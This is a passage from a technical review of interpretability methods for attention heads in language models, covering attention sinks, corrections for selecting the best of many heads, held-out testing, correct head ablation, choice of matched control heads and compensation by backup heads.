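Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, reduced sinks by adding a gate after the attention calculation. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the target's vector, so the head can reduce its output without sending attention to the first token. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% in the ordinary model to 4.8% in the gated one, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. They compared the two types of model on the same data, and in one set of experiments they also kept total parameters equal, so the models are a useful starting point for a controlled comparison.

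If the cue's weight differs between conditions in ordinary models but not in gated ones, the sink is a plausible explanation. A researcher also has to examine the gate, because it can have the same effect as the sink. If a gated head gives the cue a weight of .40 in both sentences but its gate rises from .10 to .20, the cue's contribution doubles, just as it did with the sink. Fu, Zeng and colleagues found that many heads in the gated model Qwen3-Next had low gate values, so removing the sink does not remove inactive heads.

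Other attention designs allow different tests. GPT-OSS adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which absorbs surplus attention but has no value vector, so the researcher knows exactly how much attention to exclude when renormalizing. In Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models, each weight depends only on its own raw score, so a change from .04 to .08 cannot come from competition with another token. Fu, Song and colleagues' Elastic-Softmax subtracts an amount from each softmax weight and sets negative results to zero, which breaks the log-ratio identity. If the amount is .2, weights of .5 and .3 become .3 and .1, and their ratio rises from 1.7 to 3 although the raw scores haven't changed. The researcher should calculate the ratio before the subtraction.

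The heads of separately trained gated and ordinary models do not correspond, just as heads do not correspond across models trained from different seeds. Modifying an existing model may preserve more of the correspondence. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. In this version, attention to the beginning-of-sequence token is close to zero from layer 5 onward, whereas in the original it stays high through the later layers. Running the same items through both versions would show which differences between conditions remain without the sink, although the extra training may also have changed what individual heads do.

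## Which heads should serve as the comparison?

Even fully controlled sentences leave two problems for a claim about a particular head. First, the experimenter usually picked the head because it scored best out of a hundred or more, and the best of many scores is partly luck. Correcting for multiple tests and testing the head on new items address this problem. Second, if removing the head makes the model worse, removing a different head might have made it worse too. Comparing the head with control heads addresses this problem.

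### The best of many heads

Suppose each of GPT-2's 144 heads guesses at random which noun is plausible in 32 independent items. The chance that a given head is right on at least 23 of them (72%) is

$$P(X \ge 23) = \sum_{k=23}^{32}\binom{32}{k}\frac{1}{2^{32}} = 0.010$$

By chance alone, about 1.4 of the 144 heads would reach an accuracy of 72% or more. If the heads' results are independent, the probability that at least one does is 77%. A researcher who reports only the best head will therefore usually report an accuracy of at least 72%, even if no head responds to plausibility.

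The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives .05/144, or .00035. A head then has to be right on at least 26 items (p = .0003), since 25 gives p = .001. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/144, the next smallest with .05/143, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%.

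A survey meant only to find candidate heads can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. In the usual procedure, *k* heads pass together if each has a p-value of at most .05*k*/144. Eleven heads that were each right on 24 items (p = .0035) would all pass, although none would pass Bonferroni.

Real heads are not independent, because they process the same sentences and later heads use the output of earlier ones. The Bonferroni correction is still valid but can be too strict. A permutation test takes the dependence into account. For each item, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "plausible" and "implausible" for all heads at once. After doing this for every item, the researcher records the accuracy of the best head under the new labels. The researcher repeats the procedure a thousand times, and a head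 passes if its accuracy with the real labels is higher than the recorded accuracy in at least 95% of the repetitions.

All these corrections guard only against chance results. A head that attends more to nouns for movable things would pass them easily if the plausible nouns tended to be movable.

### Choosing heads on some items and testing them on others

A corrected test can show that a head's score is too high to be luck, but the score itself remains inflated. The best of 144 guessing heads might score 72% on the items used to choose it but would average 50% on new ones. Choosing the head on one set of items and testing it on another gives an unbiased estimate. It also leaves fewer tests to correct for, so a single head chosen in advance needs only 12 of 16 new items right to reach significance (p = .04).

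Splitting the items makes each set smaller. With 16 items for selection, one or two of 144 heads performing at chance would get at least 13 right, while a head with a true accuracy of 80% would average 12.8. The researcher could easily choose the wrong head, so a split design needs more items or has to carry several heads forward.

All the sentences of an item should go into the same set. RAW-C has four sentences for each of its 84 nouns, so if a researcher splits the sentences randomly, about seven nouns in eight will appear in both halves. A head that happens to respond strongly to "lamb" would then have an advantage in both selection and testing. Splitting by noun, with 42 in each half, prevents this. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence over a series of games, followed the same principle by choosing heads on some blocks of conversation and evaluating them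 on others.

Selection can also have several stages. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention to the relevant value in a prompt, ablated the top 32 one at a time on separate prompts, and kept eight. It then tested those eight on 256 further prompts. To reach the final test, a head had to affect the output as well as attend to the relevant value.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, followed most of this procedure in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four common words, such as "plate river stone chair. plate river stone". Huang used 100 sequences to select heads and another 100 to test them. Huang measured a head's effect as the drop in the correct word's log-probability when that head was removed. The five heads with the largest effects on the selection sequences became the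 candidates.

Huang compared the candidates with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the candidates but excluded the candidates themselves.

| Heads | Average drop on new sequences | Middle 90% of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

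None of the 2,000 control sets matched the candidates. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation .974). But both halves used the same template and pool of words, so the test shows that the effect holds for new sequences, but not whether it holds for new words or kinds of prompt.

These heads may not be specialized for copying. Huang also measured their effect on simple addition and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = .27). Huang had committed to report this run whatever the outcome. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did have a significantly larger effect on copying (p = .001).

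Which heads were selected also suggests that their role is general. Three of the five are in the first layer, where a head can't be an induction head because no earlier head has copied the information that an induction head uses. One of these three, head 10, appears to be the head that dominated Ryu's pruning results and supported prediction in general. Huang concludes that removing the selected heads has a reproducible effect larger than that of removing matched controls, but does not claim that the heads compute the copying.

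### Where to apply the ablation

Huang began by auditing existing code, which turned out not to remove individual heads. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies this by a matrix $W^O$:

$$[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_{12}]\,W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W^O_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W^O_h$ is the part of the matrix that applies to it. Setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication removes exactly that head's contribution to the sum. The existing code instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the multiplication, when each number already combined contributions from all 12 heads.

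The two methods gave almost unrelated results. Their effects had a correlation of .057 across the 144 heads, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was .001. Testing on held-out items might not reveal this mistake, because removing the same mixture of heads could have a similar effect every time.

The outcome measure also matters, because accuracy can miss the effects of an ablation. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, with an average log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the correct word. A drop of 0.412 would lower this to about 29%, but the correct word could still be the model's first choice, leaving accuracy unchanged. Huang used log-probability because it avoids both limits. However, on sums that the model always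 gets wrong, a change in log-probability mainly measures general disruption and is weak evidence about arithmetic.

### How much do control sets vary?

Many studies compare the selected heads with a single random set. Two studies of models that process audio or images as well as text suggest that the outcome can depend on which heads are in the random set.

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, played recordings of six speakers to audio-language models and asked what one of the speakers talked about. Das could make the model describe a particular speaker by raising the raw scores of selected heads for that speaker's segment and lowering them for the others. The table gives the proportion of successful trials for a subset of the selected heads and for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Chance is .167.

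| Model | Heads per set | Selected subset | Five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 29 | .383 | .008, .158, .325, .383, .650 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 | .275 | .133, .142, .150, .158, .158 |
| SALMONN | 26 | .592 | .033, .033, .083, .308, .383 |

With Ultravox, the selected heads would look far better than random if compared with only the first random set, and far worse if compared with only the last. Das reports that one comparison in the study had the wrong sign until four more draws corrected it. The choice of draw matters less when the effect is large. For example, the full set of 100 selected heads in Ultravox succeeded on .990 of trials, while the best of ten random sets succeeded on .663.

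Resampling the test items, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, doesn't capture this uncertainty. The ten random sets of 100 heads had success rates between .007 and .663, with a standard deviation of about .22. Treating the 300 trials as independent would give a standard error of only about .025 for a set with a success rate of .25. As with a study that uses a single template, the narrow interval applies only to the set tested, not to random heads in general. Ryu averaged 100 draws of random heads, but the average alone doesn't show how much the draws varied or how often a random set did as much damage as the selected heads.

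In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to relevant parts of an image, mainly in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 12 methods to find such heads and took the top 100 from each. In one test, they steered the heads toward the correct part of the image and then toward a wrong part, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer differed. Individual layer-matched random sets of heads scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its controls.

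In a second test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. Random sets now had almost no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.007, while the two best selected sets lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more when the image was relevant than when it wasn't. One random set would have been enough to show this difference. The spread of the random sets therefore depends on the intervention as well as the model, and a researcher has to draw several sets to measure it.

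The number of draws also limits the p-value. If $b$ of $R$ control sets do at least as well as the selected heads, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or .048. That is too large to pass a correction for 12 comparisons, so Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 sets for their two strongest cases, which lowered the minimum to .004. The other ten cases could not have passed, however large their true effects. A Bonferroni correction for all 144 heads of GPT-2 would require at least 2,879 sets. Huang drew 1,000 sets with almost no compute by reusing the measured effects of removing each head separately. Testing the effect of removing five heads together would require a new run for every set.

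### What should the control heads have in common?

Removing a head can do more or less damage depending on its layer, partly because every later layer uses the output of the early ones. A random set with the same number of heads doesn't control for this. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, matched their random sets only on number, although the syntax heads they selected in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B tended to be in the earlier layers. Part of those heads' larger effect than random heads could therefore come from depth. The control was still useful, because it showed that heads that tracked loosely attached clauses had no more effect than random ones. The random baseline in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also matches the number of heads but not their layers.

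Controls drawn from the same range of layers as the selected heads may not have the same number of heads in each layer. In Ultravox, Das drew two sets of 100 heads from that range, and they succeeded on .453 and .527 of trials. Both did better than eight of the ten sets that matched the number of selected heads in every layer.

Layer-matched heads can still differ in how much they attend to the relevant part of the input. Kadir and Sonntag's selected heads gave the image three to six times as much attention as their layer-matched controls. They therefore drew a second kind of control, in which each replacement head also came from the same fifth of heads, ranked by attention to the image, as the head it replaced. The results changed little in the test that blocked attention to the image. Eight of the 12 selected sets beat all 20 attention-matched controls, and seven of those eight also beat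 all 20 layer-matched ones. Using both kinds of control revealed a difference in the steering test, where four sets beat all their attention-matched controls although none had beaten all its layer-matched ones.

Attention and depth can also be confounded. Das divided the 100 selected heads in Ultravox into halves by how much they attended to the audio, and the half that attended less steered better, at .850 against .647. This difference was due to depth rather than attention. When Das matched the halves on depth, the figures were .687 and .677, although one half still attended to the audio 2.5 times as much.

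The properties to match depend on the rival explanation. If the selected head at "lamb" might be an ordinary previous-token head, the controls should include heads from the same layer that attend equally strongly to the previous token. If the head's supposed function is to attend to "marinated", the controls shouldn't be matched on that attention in the test sentences, because they might then be disambiguation heads too. Controls for an ablation also shouldn't be chosen for having the same ablation effect, since that would guarantee a null result. *ObserverBench* matches controls on layer, attention selectivity and output size, but not on their effect. Close matching needs many heads. A layer of GPT-2 small has only 12, so dividing them into fifths by attention leaves two or three in each group.

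Another approach is to choose controls that are likely to do damage. Kadir and Sonntag blocked image attention in whole layers, in heads with strong sinks, and in random sets of up to 400 heads. These controls scored at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the 100 selected heads. Blocking text attention in most of these control sets badly disrupted a text-only task, so the low scores were not simply due to using unimportant heads.

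### When removing a head changes little

Controls help when an ablation has an effect, but a null result is harder to interpret because other heads may compensate. Suppose either of two heads can supply the correct answer on its own. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail, so testing heads one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Three heads in the circuit help write the correct name to the output. The model's preference for the correct name is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads reduces it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

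To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \text{ removed} \mid \text{main heads removed}) - E(u \text{ removed} \mid \text{main heads intact})$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output. A head that never matters scores zero, and so does a head that matters equally in both cases. A backup gets a positive score. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single heads in the intact model can be identical for an inactive backup and an irrelevant head, so no score based on them can always tell the two apart. In their experiment, a randomly chosen backup had a higher growth score than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model achieved 67%, where chance is 50%.

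Their control is stricter than a random draw. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the growth score identified the backups only 40% of the time. Matching on damage makes sense here because the question is whether removing the main heads in particular brings out the backups, not whether removing them does damage.

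Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on. They argue that many compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, like counterweights, and that removing the signal removes the opposition. If a counterweight normally lowers the correct answer's score by 0.5, removing the signal ends that reduction, and the model seems to recover 0.5. They tested this by weakening the signal in steps. A component's effect should stay flat and then rise if it switches on, but change in proportion to the signal if it is a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights, and straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. Some other smooth curve might fit equally well, and most of these components were not attention heads.

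Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copying became almost inactive. On either account, a head with a small ablation effect can still be important in the intact model.

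Compensation can also distort a comparison with control heads. If the selected head has backups and the control heads don't, removing the selected head may do less damage than removing a control head, even if the selected head normally contributes more. Compensation could have affected Huang's rankings as well, because several interchangeable induction heads might each have shown only a small effect when removed alone.

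Disabling groups of heads can reveal redundancy, but it needs its own control. Sashida and colleagues selected the 10% of heads in GPT-2 XL that best linked a verb to a noun in a prepositional phrase ("placed" and "shelf" in "placed a book on the shelf") and the 10% that best linked the verb to the preposition ("placed" and "on"). They then made these heads' attention uniform, except for the weight on the first token, which they left unchanged to preserve the attention sink. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell by 4.7 points for the first group, 25.2 for the second and 33.0 for both together. The combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, even though the groups share some heads. This could happen because each group partly compensates for the other, or because disabling more heads does disproportionate damage whatever their function. A researcher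 could check the second explanation by testing whether two random groups with the same sizes and overlap also have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.
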